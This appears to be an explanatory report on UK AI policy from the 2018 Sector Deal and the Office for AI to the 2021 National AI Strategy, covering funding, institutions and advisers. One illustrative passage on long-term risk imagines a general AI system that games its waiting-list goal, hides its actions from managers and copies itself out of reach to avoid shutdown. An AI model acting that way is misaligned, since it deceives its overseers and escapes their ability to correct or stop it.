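# UK Government AI Policy from the 2018 Sector Deal to the 2021 National AI Strategy

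## How did the UK come to have an AI policy?

The United Kingdom's first policy for artificial intelligence (AI) grew out of an economic plan. In 2017 ministers identified AI as an industry that might make the country richer. In April 2018 they and the industry agreed the AI Sector Deal, a package of funding and commitments. Ministers also set up an Office for AI to run policy, and an AI Council and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) to advise on it. In September 2021 the government published its *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower".

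Most of that strategy dealt with growth, but in it the government also said that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". This is roughly the risk that a future machine with something like the human range of abilities would act against its builders' wishes. Researchers at a few universities had been arguing about that risk for years, but it had played no part in the policy's beginnings.

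### An industry to grow

Theresa May became prime minister in July 2016, weeks after the referendum on leaving the European Union, and an industrial strategy was one of her first projects. In January 2017, her government published a green paper (a consultation document) that named AI as a major opportunity. The government's Digital Strategy, published in March, announced an independent review of the AI industry. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, chief executive of BenevolentAI's technology division, BenevolentTech, led the review. Ministers asked them how AI could best thrive and grow in the UK.

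Hall and Pesenti (2017), in *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK*, published on 15 October, made eighteen recommendations on skills, data, research and the adoption of AI. The UK government summarised them in its press release for the launch, *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017). Under the recommendations, industry would pay for a new master's programme, and conversion courses would bring in people from other fields. Developers would get more data to work with, including data from publicly funded research, under arrangements that people and organisations could trust. The Alan Turing Institute, until then the national institute for data science, would become a national institute for AI. Firms and public bodies would get help identifying where AI could raise their productivity.

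Ministers had asked Hall and Pesenti what was holding the AI industry back, and they found shortages of trained people and usable data. Their closest proposal to a safety measure was for the Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection regulator) and the Turing Institute to develop a framework for explaining decisions made with AI. This would help someone who had been refused a loan by a bank's software, but it has little to do with whether people could keep control of a much more powerful system.

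Ministers expected large economic gains from AI, but their figures did not match. In October the government said in a press release that AI could be worth £630 billion to the UK economy, without giving a date. Six weeks later it cited an estimate of £232 billion by 2030.

The second figure comes from the UK government's *Industrial Strategy*, the white paper that followed the green paper and was published on 27 November 2017. It set out four "Grand Challenges", changes in technology and society in which ministers thought the UK could lead. These were AI and data, clean growth, the future of mobility and the needs of an ageing society.

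The UK government made several promises under the AI and data challenge that shaped its AI policy for the next four years. An industry-led AI Council would provide leadership across the economy, supported by a new Office for AI, starting with six sectors including cybersecurity and agricultural technology. The government would spend £45 million on doctoral places in AI and related subjects, adding at least 200 a year by 2020–21. It set aside £9 million for the CDEI, which it described as a "world-first advisory body", and £10 million to help regulators test new approaches to emerging technologies.

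One of the four priorities under this challenge was to lead the world in the "safe and ethical use of data and artificial intelligence". Ministers were thinking about personal data, fairness and public trust. They wrote of giving confidence to citizens and business, and said that data should be used in a way "both safe and fair to individuals". Trust mattered to them partly because people are slow to adopt a technology they distrust. Their concerns were narrower than those of later debates about AI safety, and the chapter does not mention artificial general intelligence.

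### Deals and command papers

Under the Industrial Strategy, a sector deal was an agreement between the government and a sector's leading firms or bodies on what each would contribute, in money or action, to raise the sector's productivity. AI was among the first four sectors to get one, along with life sciences, construction and the automotive industry. By June 2019 the UK government's *Introduction to sector deals* covered ten, including rail and tourism. The deal therefore treated AI as one of several industries that ministers wanted to help, rather than as uniquely important or dangerous.

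"White paper" usually means a document in which the government sets out major policy proposals, but according to The National Archives' *Should a document be a Command Paper?*, neither "white paper" nor "green paper" has a formal definition in official publishing. "Command paper" does have a settled meaning, which is a document that a minister presents to Parliament, nominally at the command of the sovereign. The National Archives' *Types of parliamentary paper* gives white papers, green papers and major strategy documents as typical examples. The government presented both the 2017 Industrial Strategy and the 2021 National AI Strategy as command papers.

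A command paper does not make law, and no statute requires the government to present one. Ministers present these papers on their own authority, as *Command Papers* explains in Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure. A command paper therefore states the government's position, whoever drafted it, and members of Parliament can question ministers about it, but it does not oblige anyone to spend money or pass a bill.

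In March 2021, six months before the National AI Strategy appeared, Boris Johnson's government replaced the Industrial Strategy with a Plan for Growth. The business and economic environment had changed, according to a notice on the UK government's *Industrial Strategy* page about the Grand Challenges. The AI bodies that the Industrial Strategy had led to survived.

### Who ran AI policy

Two departments shared responsibility for AI policy. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) was in charge of industrial strategy and the science budget. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) was responsible for the technology sector and much of data policy, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was part of it. The Office for AI reported to both departments.

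BEIS and DCMS shared responsibility for AI policy from the start. Ministers intended the Hall–Pesenti review to inform policy in both departments, and secretaries of state Greg Clark (BEIS) and Karen Bradley (DCMS) both welcomed it. Six months later, the UK government's *AI Sector Deal* carried the names of Clark and Matt Hancock, who had succeeded Bradley. Hall and Pesenti also signed its foreword. Pesenti had by then left BenevolentTech to become vice president of AI at Facebook.

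Research money went through a separate body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which began work in April 2018. It brought together the existing research councils, which fund academic science, and Innovate UK, which funds innovation in business. BEIS gave UKRI its budget and could steer it towards broad priorities, so a minister could press for a programme on a particular question in AI. But under a long-standing convention, which Parliament wrote into law in 2017, researchers rather than ministers judge which individual proposals deserve support.

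Downing Street, meaning the prime minister and their staff, had no AI department of its own, but its central place in government gave it influence. As prime minister, May chaired the Economy and Industrial Strategy Cabinet Committee, which was responsible for driving the strategy's delivery across government. Prime ministers also choose the secretaries of state and bring in their own special advisers.

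A special adviser is a political appointee who helps a minister. Legally, special advisers are temporary civil servants, but they need not be impartial or be hired through open competition. The Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Special Advisers* (2016) allowed them to pass on a minister's instructions, take part in long-term policy planning and comment on the advice that officials were preparing. They could not "suppress or supplant" that advice, authorise public spending or manage civil servants other than fellow advisers. The prime minister had to approve every appointment, and an adviser's job ended when the minister's did.

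That role is modest on paper, but in practice a great deal depends on whom the adviser works for. The Institute for Government's *Special advisers* notes that some have more influence in a department than its junior ministers, because the secretary of state picked them personally and trusts them. Its best-known example from these years is Dominic Cummings, Johnson's "chief adviser" until November 2020, who seems to have had a wide, undefined brief. Such influence can leave few traces in official papers, making it hard to tell afterwards who was behind a particular policy.

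### The vocabulary of long-term risk

The government's 2017 white paper defined AI as technologies able to "perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence", with examples including speech recognition and translation. Specialists call a system built for one such task narrow AI. **Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** means a system that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can. Between 2017 and 2022 AGI was hypothetical, and experts disagreed widely about when, or whether, anyone would build it.

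**Alignment** means getting an AI system's goals and behaviour to match what its makers or users intend. Non-aligned AI, also termed "non-human-aligned" in the 2021 strategy, has goals or behaviour that depart from those intentions.

An example shows how a narrow system's failure differs from the worry about AGI. Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads chest scans. The developers trained it on images from one make of scanner, but the hospital uses another, and the program misses tumours. Patients may die. However, the program does only one job, and once doctors notice the mistakes, they can switch it off and go back to reading the scans themselves.

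Suppose a health service gives a far more general system the task of cutting waiting lists, along with access to its records, budgets and email. The system finds that the quickest way to shorten the lists is to make them harder to join. Managers would want to stop it. A system that could plan well across many fields might predict this and hide what it was doing, or copy itself somewhere out of reach, because it couldn't cut waiting lists if it were switched off. The system would not need to be malicious, only to have a badly specified goal and enough ability to get round the people who would correct it. Sceptics doubted that such capable systems were close, or that they would resist correction if they were built.

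An **existential risk** is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. **Extreme risk**, the wider term in UK policy debate, covers rare threats that would cause very large and widespread harm. A pandemic that killed tens of millions would be extreme but not existential, because humanity would recover. The distinction matters when reading official documents because a government can prepare for extreme risks in general without taking a view on AGI.

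### Timeline, 2017 to 2022

The UK had four prime ministers in this period, six secretaries of state at BEIS and seven at DCMS. The DCMS secretary had been in post for a week when the National AI Strategy came out.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | May's government publishes its industrial strategy green paper; Greg Clark is at BEIS and Karen Bradley at DCMS |
| March 2017 | The government announces the AI review in its Digital Strategy |
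| 15 October 2017 | Hall and Pesenti publish their review |
| 27 November 2017 | The government publishes the Industrial Strategy white paper |
| 8 January 2018 | Matt Hancock replaces Bradley at DCMS |
| 1 April 2018 | UKRI begins work |
| 26 April 2018 | The government and the industry announce the AI Sector Deal |
| 9 July 2018 | Jeremy Wright replaces Hancock at DCMS |
| November 2018 | The government names the CDEI's first board |
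| 16 May 2019 | The government names the members of the AI Council |
| 24 July 2019 | Boris Johnson replaces May as prime minister; Andrea Leadsom takes over BEIS and Nicky Morgan DCMS |
| 12 December 2019 | Johnson wins a general election |
| 13 February 2020 | Alok Sharma takes over BEIS and Oliver Dowden DCMS |
| November 2020 | Dominic Cummings leaves Downing Street |
| 6 January 2021 | The AI Council publishes its AI Roadmap |
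| 8 January 2021 | Kwasi Kwarteng replaces Sharma at BEIS |
| 3 March 2021 | The government publishes its Plan for Growth |
| 15 September 2021 | Nadine Dorries replaces Dowden at DCMS |
| 22 September 2021 | The government publishes the National AI Strategy |
| 3 December 2021 | A House of Lords committee publishes *Preparing for Extreme Risks* |
| 8 December 2021 | The CDEI publishes its roadmap on AI assurance |
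| 24 February 2022 | The Act founding the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) becomes law |
| 18 July 2022 | The government publishes its AI Action Plan and a policy paper on regulating AI |
| 6 September 2022 | Liz Truss replaces Johnson as prime minister; Jacob Rees-Mogg takes over BEIS and Michelle Donelan DCMS |
| 25 October 2022 | Rishi Sunak replaces Truss as prime minister; Grant Shapps takes over BEIS and Donelan stays at DCMS |
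| 19 December 2022 | The government publishes its Resilience Framework |

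## What did the 2018 AI Sector Deal commit the government and industry to?

The AI Sector Deal of 26 April 2018 was the government's response to the Hall–Pesenti review. It was a policy paper rather than a contract. Clark and Hancock could commit their departments, but their co-signatories, Hall and Pesenti, could not bind the rest of the industry. According to the government's launch press release, *Tech sector backs British AI industry with multi million pound investment* (2018), more than 50 companies and organisations "contributed to the development" of the deal. Some made specific pledges under their own names, but the deal attributes other pledges only to "industry".

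### Five headings

The UK government arranged the deal under the five "foundations of productivity" in its Industrial Strategy: ideas, people, infrastructure, business environment and places.

"Ideas" meant research and its use in business. The largest sum specifically for AI was £300 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UKRI, for research in data science and AI. The government also promised £93 million for robots and AI in dangerous places such as nuclear sites and deep mines, and industry was to add £69 million. Up to £20 million would go on AI for services such as law and insurance, with up to £12 million from industry.

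Under "people", the government promised £100 million for doctoral training centres and at least 1,000 government-supported PhD places at any one time by 2025. Industry would put an estimated £60 million towards the studentships and pay for a new master's programme, starting with 200 students a year. The accounting software firm Sage was running a pilot to interest 150 teenagers in AI careers. Ministers also listed earlier measures, such as doubling the number of visas for people of "exceptional talent" to 2,000 a year.

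The Deal's main infrastructure funding was more than £1 billion for 5G and full-fibre broadband, which the whole economy would use. For AI in particular, the government promised to publish more public data in formats suitable for machine learning and to explore new ways for organisations to share private data. AI developers agreed to work on technical standards so that their systems could operate together.

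"Business environment" covered the Office for AI, the AI Council and the CDEI. It also included a £2.5 billion investment fund at the state-owned British Business Bank, open to innovative firms of all kinds. Senior industry figures would sit on the AI Council, and Global Brain, a Japanese venture capital firm, planned to invest £35 million in British start-ups over five years.

Under "places", the government put £21 million over four years into turning Tech City UK, which supported technology start-ups, into a national network called Tech Nation. BT was investing in a £29 million research cluster with Ulster University. IQE, a Welsh semiconductor company, would spend £38 million alongside Cardiff University on a factory for components used in AI.

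These companies mostly promised things that suited their own businesses, and some of the work had begun before the deal. The government's list of investments by "AI powerhouses" included Google's planned London headquarters and Amazon's hiring during 2017. These investments were evidence that companies found Britain attractive, but they don't show that the deal changed what the companies did.

### The £1 billion headline

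The UK government advertised "a £1 billion deal" in its press release. The figure in the deal itself was up to £0.95 billion, with £603 million in newly allocated money and £342 million from existing budgets. According to the press release, the new money consisted of "more than £300 million" of government funding and "almost £300 million" of private investment, so new public money made up only about a third of the advertised £1 billion.

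Even that third may not have been entirely new money. A version of the press release for Wales, the UK government's *Wales' thriving AI sector set to benefit from £1 billion* (2018), reports that EPSRC had committed £300 million to new research projects. The two figures are so close that the EPSRC commitment probably made up most of the government's new money, although ministers did not say so. EPSRC exists to fund research, and without the deal it might have spent some of the £300 million on other science.

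The government did not itemise the £342 million that came from existing budgets. It probably included £83 million for 159 AI research grants that EPSRC was already funding.

It did not itemise the private money either, but the pledges suggest how the figure of "almost £300 million" might have been reached. Industry's shares of the robotics, services and doctoral programmes come to £141 million. Adding £35 million from Global Brain and up to £110 million that Chrysalix, a Vancouver venture capital firm, was to invest from a new European headquarters in the UK makes £286 million. The match may be a coincidence, since including the BT and IQE projects would bring the total to £353 million.

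If the guess is right, about half of the private money was venture capital. Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies in the hope of a return, and none of this money had to go to the deal's own programmes. The Chrysalix figure was also generous. The firm expected to invest 40 to 60 per cent of a $250 million fund through its European base, and £110 million is roughly the top of that range at the exchange rate of the time. Some of that money could have gone to companies outside the UK.

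Other large sums in the document lay outside the £0.95 billion total. In *Margot James' statement on AI Sector Deal*, the digital minister said the package sat "alongside" £250 million for self-driving and connected vehicles and the £1.7 billion Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, which funds research in many industries. The £93 million for robotics came from that fund, so it may not be part of the total either. The deal also included £406 million for maths, digital and technical education, which almost certainly lay outside the total because it is more than either of the total's public components.

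Some coverage misstated these figures. ITPro's *Government and tech sector invest £1 billion in the UK's AI future* said more than 50 companies would pay £300 million into an "AI research fund", but no such fund existed. Pinsent Masons' *UK government announces new AI 'sector deal' with tech industry* put the companies' investment at more than £300 million, which was the government's figure for its own share.

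The £0.95 billion is best read as a ceiling on what several parties said they would spend. Their timetables differed, so the total can't be converted into an annual budget. In 2023 a minister said the government had spent more than £2.5 billion on AI over the previous decade, according to PublicTechnology's *Government has spent £2.5bn on AI in past decade* (2023). That is about £250 million a year, so the new public money in the deal equalled a little over one average year of government AI spending.

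### What the government reported back

In March 2019 the House of Commons business committee gave qualified support to sector deals in general, according to New Power's *Sector deals get qualified support from BEIS select committee*. The committee wanted clearer criteria for agreeing deals. It also urged ministers to make sure the promised funding arrived, Research Professional News reported.

The UK government published its own progress report on the deal, *AI Sector Deal – one year on*, in May 2019, and a final list, *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal*, in 2021. The table compares the two reports with the original promises.

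| Promise in April 2018 | What the government had reported by May 2021 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 government-supported PhD places at any one time by 2025 | 16 training centres, delivering 1,000 new PhDs over five years | Under way, but with a different measure |
| An industry-funded master's programme, starting with 200 students a year | 18 named organisations funding places or work placements | Launched; no student numbers |
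| An assessment of whether master's conversion courses were needed | Up to 2,500 places, including up to 1,000 government scholarships | Went beyond the promise |
| Guidance on explaining AI decisions | Published by the Information Commissioner's Office and the Turing Institute | Delivered |
| A Tech Nation programme for AI firms in two or three clusters | 29 firms in the first year and 32 in the second, from several regions | Delivered in a different form |
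| Up to £20 million for AI in services | £3 million for three research projects and £13 million for 40 AI and data projects | Probably mostly delivered, though the reports do not link the £13 million to this promise |
| Exploration of data trusts | Three pilots | Delivered as worded |
| Almost £300 million of private investment | No total | Cannot be checked |

The change in the PhD promise is easy to miss because the number stayed at 1,000. If 200 students start each year and each takes four years, 1,000 will have started after five years, but only about 800 will be studying at any one time. The government could still have met its original target by counting students on other programmes. The launch-day press release had already used the looser wording, "1,000 new government funded AI PhDs".

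The government had planned the AI Council's first meeting for the second quarter of 2018, but in May 2019 it was still promising one by the summer.

The 2021 list also includes items that were not in the deal, so they are not evidence that the 2018 commitments were kept. The largest sum on the list is £210 million for a computing centre in north-west England, with £172 million from the government and £38 million from IBM. Ministers also counted the UK's founding membership of the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum, and a research agreement with the United States.

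The larger gap is about money, as neither report mentions the investments planned by Global Brain and Chrysalix or how much of the £603 million anyone had spent. The Office for AI was also supposed to agree "success metrics" for each section of the deal, but neither report contains results against any. The public record is therefore a poor guide to whether industry paid what the headline implied, though it is fairly good on whether courses, guidance and institutions came into being.

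### Data trusts

Hall and Pesenti had recommended data trusts because organisations often hold data that would be useful to others but are afraid to share it. In the deal, the government described these trusts as arrangements in which the parties have "defined rights and responsibilities" over shared data. It promised to explore them with industry, and businesses promised to suggest uses for them.

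The Office for AI and Innovate UK sought help from the Open Data Institute, a non-profit body that promotes better use of data. The institute defined a data trust more tightly, as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". The organisations that supply the data hand decisions about access to trustees, instead of simply signing an agreement with one another. The trustees have a binding duty to serve the trust's purpose. Data trusts borrow from trust law but are "not legal trusts".

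One of the institute's pilots, in London, shows why this might help. Companies that run charging points for electric cars know which ones are free, car clubs know where their vehicles are, and sensors record which parking spaces are empty. An app that combined this data would help drivers, but the data is commercially sensitive and a company may not want a rival to have it. A trustee with no stake in the market could let the app's developers use the data and refuse other requests.

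That pilot, run with the Greater London Authority and the Royal Borough of Greenwich, also covered data from the heating system of a council housing block. A second pilot was about whether wildlife recordings could help researchers and software developers fight illegal trade in animals. The third, with the charity WRAP, concerned food waste. All three ended on 31 March 2019, about four months after they began.

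The institute reported "huge demand" for data trusts and concluded that they could work well where the parties' interests conflict. It found no standard model, because each trust would have to suit its own circumstances and risks. The UK government acknowledged that the work had covered only the first stages of a trust's life, "scoping and co-design", so the pilots did not show whether a trust would work once it was handling real data.

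Jeni Tennison, the institute's chief executive, asked for money to develop pilots such as the wildlife one further, and for research into alternatives such as data cooperatives. The wildlife project's leader said she was looking for new funds to set up a trust. Ministers welcomed the findings but announced no money for this work alongside them.

Two years later, in March 2021, a working group of the AI Council and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body concerned with data and AI, published *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship*, which still treated data trusts as one option alongside cooperatives and ordinary contracts. The government's list of achievements that May included the three pilots but no working trust. Ministers had kept their promise to explore the idea, but three short studies could not ensure the "fair and equitable data sharing between organisations" that the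 deal had also mentioned.

### Safety without AGI

The deal often uses the words "safe" and "ethical", usually about data, as the Industrial Strategy had. The government wanted data sharing to be secure and people to receive explanations of decisions made by software. In the robotics programme, "safer" referred to physical safety, since a robot can inspect a nuclear plant in place of a worker.

Clark gave a commercial reason for caring about ethics, saying in the press release that misuse of AI "puts the whole sector under scrutiny and undermines public confidence". EPSRC was also spending £11 million on 11 university projects about privacy and the security of shared data.

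The deal does not mention AGI, superintelligence or any long-term risk from AI, and neither do the progress reports of 2019 and 2021. The closest it comes is a passage in which the government praised DeepMind, the London company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, for building a program that beat the world's best player of the board game Go, and then a version that taught itself to beat the first. Ministers presented these achievements as a reason to invest in Britain.

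The passage on AGI in the 2021 strategy therefore had no precedent in the government's main AI agreement under Theresa May. The omission doesn't prove that nobody in government had thought about AGI, because sector deals, including those for construction and the automotive industry, were about productivity and were not the place to speculate about the distant future.

### Was it good industrial policy?

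The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the technology industry, published an essay in 2024 on a decade of British industrial policy for AI. The essay mainly criticises ministers for treating AI as an "arms race" between countries and trying to do well in it without asking what the country needed. They measured success by the number of start-ups, private investment and the volume of research. They assumed that a bigger AI industry would benefit the public, and gave little thought to which kinds of AI would.

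The deal fits this description quite well. The signatories warned in their foreword that "other countries will seize the advantage" if Britain waited, and the government presented the arrival of foreign investors as a success in itself. The deal directed some money towards particular ends, including early diagnosis of disease, but most of its commitments would have helped AI firms whatever they made.

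The essay also calls the investments of this period "relatively small" and says that May's government talked about intervention more than it practised it. Ministers seldom used stronger powers such as regulation, blocking foreign takeovers or buying stakes in important companies. In the week of the deal, the European Commission raised its AI research funding to €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020, Pinsent Masons reported. This is only a rough comparison, because that money was for all 28 EU countries, including the UK.

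The essay also argues that Britain's strength was narrow. Excluding DeepMind reduces the UK's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers from 7.2 per cent to 1.9 per cent. By 2023 the country had 1.4 per cent of the world's computing capacity and ranked tenth, down from third in 2005. These figures weaken the claim that the UK was a superpower, but a deal signed in 2018 cannot have caused most of the decline in computing.

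The deal's defenders at the time were mainly people with a part in it. Hall said that it had turned her review's recommendations "into reality", and techUK, the industry trade association, called it a "clear blueprint". In 2019 the UK government pointed out that venture capital investment in British AI companies had risen almost sixfold in five years, and that in 2018 these companies had raised nearly twice as much as French and German ones combined. Most of those five years came before the deal, however, so the figures show only that ministers had backed an industry that was already growing.

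Defenders of the deal have a better argument in what it was designed to supply. Hall and Pesenti had said that Britain lacked trained people, and the government went on to fund doctoral centres and thousands of places on conversion courses, which would be useful whichever kinds of AI turned out to matter. Even the AI Now essay concedes that the modest spending of these years "did seed some institutions" that became important later, naming the CDEI and the Turing Institute.

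## What was the Office for AI, and what power did it have?

Ministers created the Office for AI, a team of civil servants shared by BEIS and DCMS, to carry out the Sector Deal. Lord Henley (2018) called it "a new delivery body within the government" in *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer from that April. Over the next three years it became the government's main AI policy team, and in September 2021 it published the National AI Strategy. It had no legal powers of its own and needed others to agree to do most of what it wanted done.

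### Two departments in charge

The science minister, George Freeman (2022), said in another parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the Office reported to directors in both BEIS and DCMS and was accountable to both secretaries of state. A director is a senior official, normally two ranks below the permanent secretary who runs a department. A proposal from the Office therefore had to go up two chains of command, whose leaders kept changing.

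Junior ministers handled more of the detail. In June 2018 Sam Gyimah at BEIS and Margot James at DCMS signed the *Letter from Sam Gyimah MP and Margot James MP to Lord Clement-Jones* (2018), the government's response to a House of Lords inquiry into AI. By 2020 the equivalent ministers were Amanda Solloway and Caroline Dinenage.

Sana Khareghani, a civil servant and computer scientist, became head of the Office in May 2018. Her first tasks were to plan how to carry out each section of the Sector Deal and to decide how to measure progress, according to Research Professional News' *Computer scientist to lead government's AI office* (2018). Lorna Gratton became co-head in May 2020, taking over from Gila Sacks, who moved to NHS Test and Trace, as peers noted in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020). Gratton was also the director for digital and technology policy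 at DCMS, so the Office was only part of her job.

Civil servants ran the Office and provided the secretariat for the AI Council, which was an advisory committee. Some press reports got this wrong. UKAuthority's *Appointments endorse need for cross-sector AI collaboration* described three outside experts, including Wendy Hall, as leading the Office, and PublicTechnology's *Government names DeepMind chief as top AI adviser* described the Council as overseeing the Office's work.

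### Staff and money

Neither department seems to have published the Office's headcount or budget for any year from 2018 to 2022. In January 2022 Freeman was asked about the coming year's budget and where the money came from. He replied that departmental business planning would determine the amount, then mentioned the planned rise in public research spending to £20 billion a year. When an MP asked DCMS for three years of its own spending on AI, the department replied that the information was "not readily available", according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

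The programmes the Office worked on had budgets separate from its running costs, and other bodies often handled the money. In a letter to the Lords, Solloway (2020) put the government's investment in master's conversion courses at £13.5 million. The Office for Students, which regulates universities in England, ran the competition to provide them.

The Office helped to match companies with universities for the industry-funded master's programme. By August 2020 this had created over 70 new places, against the 200 a year promised in the Sector Deal. When an MP asked how effective the Office had been, the minister Paul Scully (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to this programme. The government's grant statistics for 2020 to 2021 list a grant under the Office's name.

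### What it could decide alone

Solloway described the Office's role as "to coordinate AI policy thinking across Government". It could commission evidence, bring people together, draft policy and, with ministers' approval, publish guidance. Other bodies held most of the powers needed to act on this work. Gratton told the Lords that each sector's regulator decided what rules its sector needed. The *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gave responsibility for the use of AI within government to the Government Digital Service (GDS), which answered to a Cabinet Office minister.

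| Area of policy | Who could act | What the Office for AI did |
|---|---|---|
| AI in public services | GDS and individual departments | Wrote guidance with GDS |
| Government purchases of AI | The public bodies buying it, with help from the Crown Commercial Service | Wrote guidelines for buyers |
| Rules for companies | Each sector's regulator | Sat on a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations |
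| Research grants | UKRI | Worked with UKRI on skills and talent |
| University courses | The Office for Students and the universities | Helped to develop courses and find sponsors |

### Guidance, purchasing and a survey

The Office's best-known product was a guide it published with the Government Digital Service (GDS) in 2019 to help senior civil servants understand what AI is and where it might be useful. The guide came out of a review of how the public sector could use AI, which the government announced in the autumn 2018 Budget, according to the law firm Wiggin.

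Solloway gave the Lords an example of such a use from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which supervises the garages that carry out MOTs, the annual roadworthiness tests for vehicles. To find garages committing fraud, the agency ran three months of test data through a program that grouped garages with similar behaviour. It then combined the results with each garage's disciplinary record to produce a risk score, and ranked every garage in Great Britain.

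The Alan Turing Institute wrote the guide's section on ethics and safety, which became official guidance once ministers approved it. A team planning a system like the one for garages would begin with a set of values to help it think about whom the project might affect. It would apply practical principles while designing the system, and follow a fixed process to make sure it kept to both. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards, made these values and principles central to its own review of AI. The Ministry of Justice began adapting the guidance for criminal justice.

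The Office's work on buying AI grew out of an agreement Matt Hancock made with the World Economic Forum at Davos in 2018. The Office lent an official to the Forum's centre in San Francisco to help write guidelines for public buyers. It tested them at the business department and published a UK version in June 2020. Ministers hoped careful purchasing would help set standards for the market. The Crown Commercial Service, the government's purchasing agency, then opened an AI marketplace where public bodies could find suppliers.

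The Office could not make anyone follow these guidelines. In October 2020 Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords inquiry, asked whether the government needed to do more to ensure compliance. Gratton said it "remains to be seen what level of compliance we get". Another witness had told peers that help with procurement was not reaching local government well, which Gratton called "slightly disappointing".

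The Office was also responsible for a study of the AI labour market. The UK government found that 62 per cent of the firms surveyed had staff in AI roles who had trained in the previous year, about the same proportion as in the economy as a whole. Only 24 per cent offered training in AI ethics, which ministers had been promoting since 2017.

The Office was the AI Council's secretariat. It gave the Council information and put it in touch with other teams, including the one working on the National Data Strategy. In January 2021 the Council recommended a national strategy for AI. Ministers were still considering the idea in late February, so the Office had at most seven months between their decision and the strategy's publication.

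### An adviser from DeepMind

On 26 June 2018 the government named Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of DeepMind, as adviser to the Office. He would give "expert industry guidance" on building the country's skills and capability in AI, according to the UK government's *World-leading expert Demis Hassabis to advise new Government Office for Artificial Intelligence*. Ministers did not say in the announcement how long he would serve, how much time he would give, whether he would be paid, or how he would keep the role separate from his company's interests.

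Hassabis said he looked forward to Britain "making the case globally for AI's safe and ethical deployment". The Jersey Evening Post's *DeepMind co-founder among experts to advise Government on using AI* (2018) reported that he also tweeted about keeping the country at the forefront of "safe & ethical AI". He did not explain what he meant by "safe". DeepMind's declared aim was to "solve intelligence", so he was well placed to discuss AGI with officials, but there seems to be no public record of whether he did.

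Very little is known about his advice on anything else. The UK government still listed him as adviser to the Office in May 2021. Hassabis (2023), in *Module 2*, his written answers to the official Covid-19 inquiry, left the role out of a summary of his career. The omission proves little, since the inquiry was asking about the pandemic. But he gave the date and substance of the one meeting he attended at SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, and mentioned commenting on a few papers for Dominic Cummings. The public record of his three years or so as adviser to the Office is thinner, consisting of a press release, a tweet and a line in a list.

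The conflict of interest was real, because the Office dealt with questions that affected DeepMind and its parent company, Alphabet, including access to public data. The Lords had warned that small firms struggled to get large datasets, while big technology companies, mostly American-owned, could buy data or generate their own. In the UK government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), published the same month as the appointment, ministers asked the Office and the two advisory bodies to explore how businesses of all sizes could use public data fairly. If officials had asked Hassabis whether hospitals should offer their scans to every developer on equal terms, even an honest answer could have affected his own company's prospects.

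Ministers had good reasons to want Hassabis anyway. Hancock called DeepMind "the world's best AI company", and few people in Britain knew as much about the most advanced research. Hassabis could only advise, and the Office had little power. But these reasons don't explain why the public was told so little about the terms of his appointment.

A later government was more open in a similar case. When the technology investor Matt Clifford became the prime minister's unpaid adviser on AI opportunities in 2025, he declared his outside interests and agreed safeguards with a permanent secretary, according to the minister Feryal Clark (2025) in *Matt Clifford*. The UK government published the conditions, which barred him from making new investments in the relevant fields and from taking part in decisions to buy or sell existing ones. It seems to have published nothing comparable for Hassabis. He may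 have declared his interests privately, and no public evidence suggests that DeepMind gained from his role, but outsiders could not check.

### Was it too small and too junior?

After questioning ministers in October 2020, peers praised the government for setting up a range of AI bodies but called for "more and better coordination", which "must start at the top". They wanted a Cabinet committee to take charge of AI policy and commission a five-year strategy. Ministers replied that they were considering a national strategy, which would cover governance, including the role of Cabinet committees, but they did not commit to setting up a Cabinet committee on AI.

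The hearing had given the peers some grounds for concern. Solloway, the science minister, had asked for a grid showing which parts of government did what because she "was not quite sure where everything sat". Dinenage remarked that the grid looked "quite complicated". Councils and small companies were unlikely to find the arrangement easier to understand than Solloway did.

Dinenage thought that spreading responsibility was a strength, because other departments might lose interest if one minister in one department were in charge of AI. As a health minister, she had inherited a strategy for carers that considered only the health department's point of view and left out carers on benefits and children who were carers. She brought in other departments, and seven ministers signed the final version. Clement-Jones called hers the most sophisticated argument he had heard against a single AI minister.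 Her argument supports involving other departments, but a senior minister responsible for AI could have done that too.

Gratton said that the Office gave colleagues across government a "focal point". She was defending her own unit, but its work partly supports her claim. The Office needed GDS and the Turing Institute for the public sector guide, and the Crown Commercial Service for the marketplace. All three cooperated, but they also had their own reasons to want the work done. Neither Gratton nor the ministers gave an example of the Office persuading a reluctant department to change course.

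In June 2023, the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former foreign secretary William Hague recommended "sharpening" the Office so that it could better anticipate technological change. In *A New National Purpose*, Blair and Hague (2023) argued that the government's advisory channels had missed the importance of transformers, the design behind modern chatbots, until ChatGPT was in the headlines. They were writing with hindsight, and they also faulted the Turing Institute and the University of Cambridge.

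The evidence supports the criticism that the Office was too junior to settle disagreements between departments, although it could do useful work where they already agreed. Without a headcount, nobody outside government can say whether it was also too small. More staff would have let it write more guidance but would not have given it authority over anyone.

### Who worked on long-term risk?

Ministers' published descriptions of the Office before September 2021 include no post or team for long-term risk or for AI safety, meaning keeping control of very capable systems. *Office for Artificial Intelligence*, from the digital advertising trade body IAB UK, reproduces an early version of the Office's mission, which had three strands. One, "Society", covered ethics, governance and the future of work. The other two were encouraging organisations to adopt AI and providing the skills, data and investment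 to build it.

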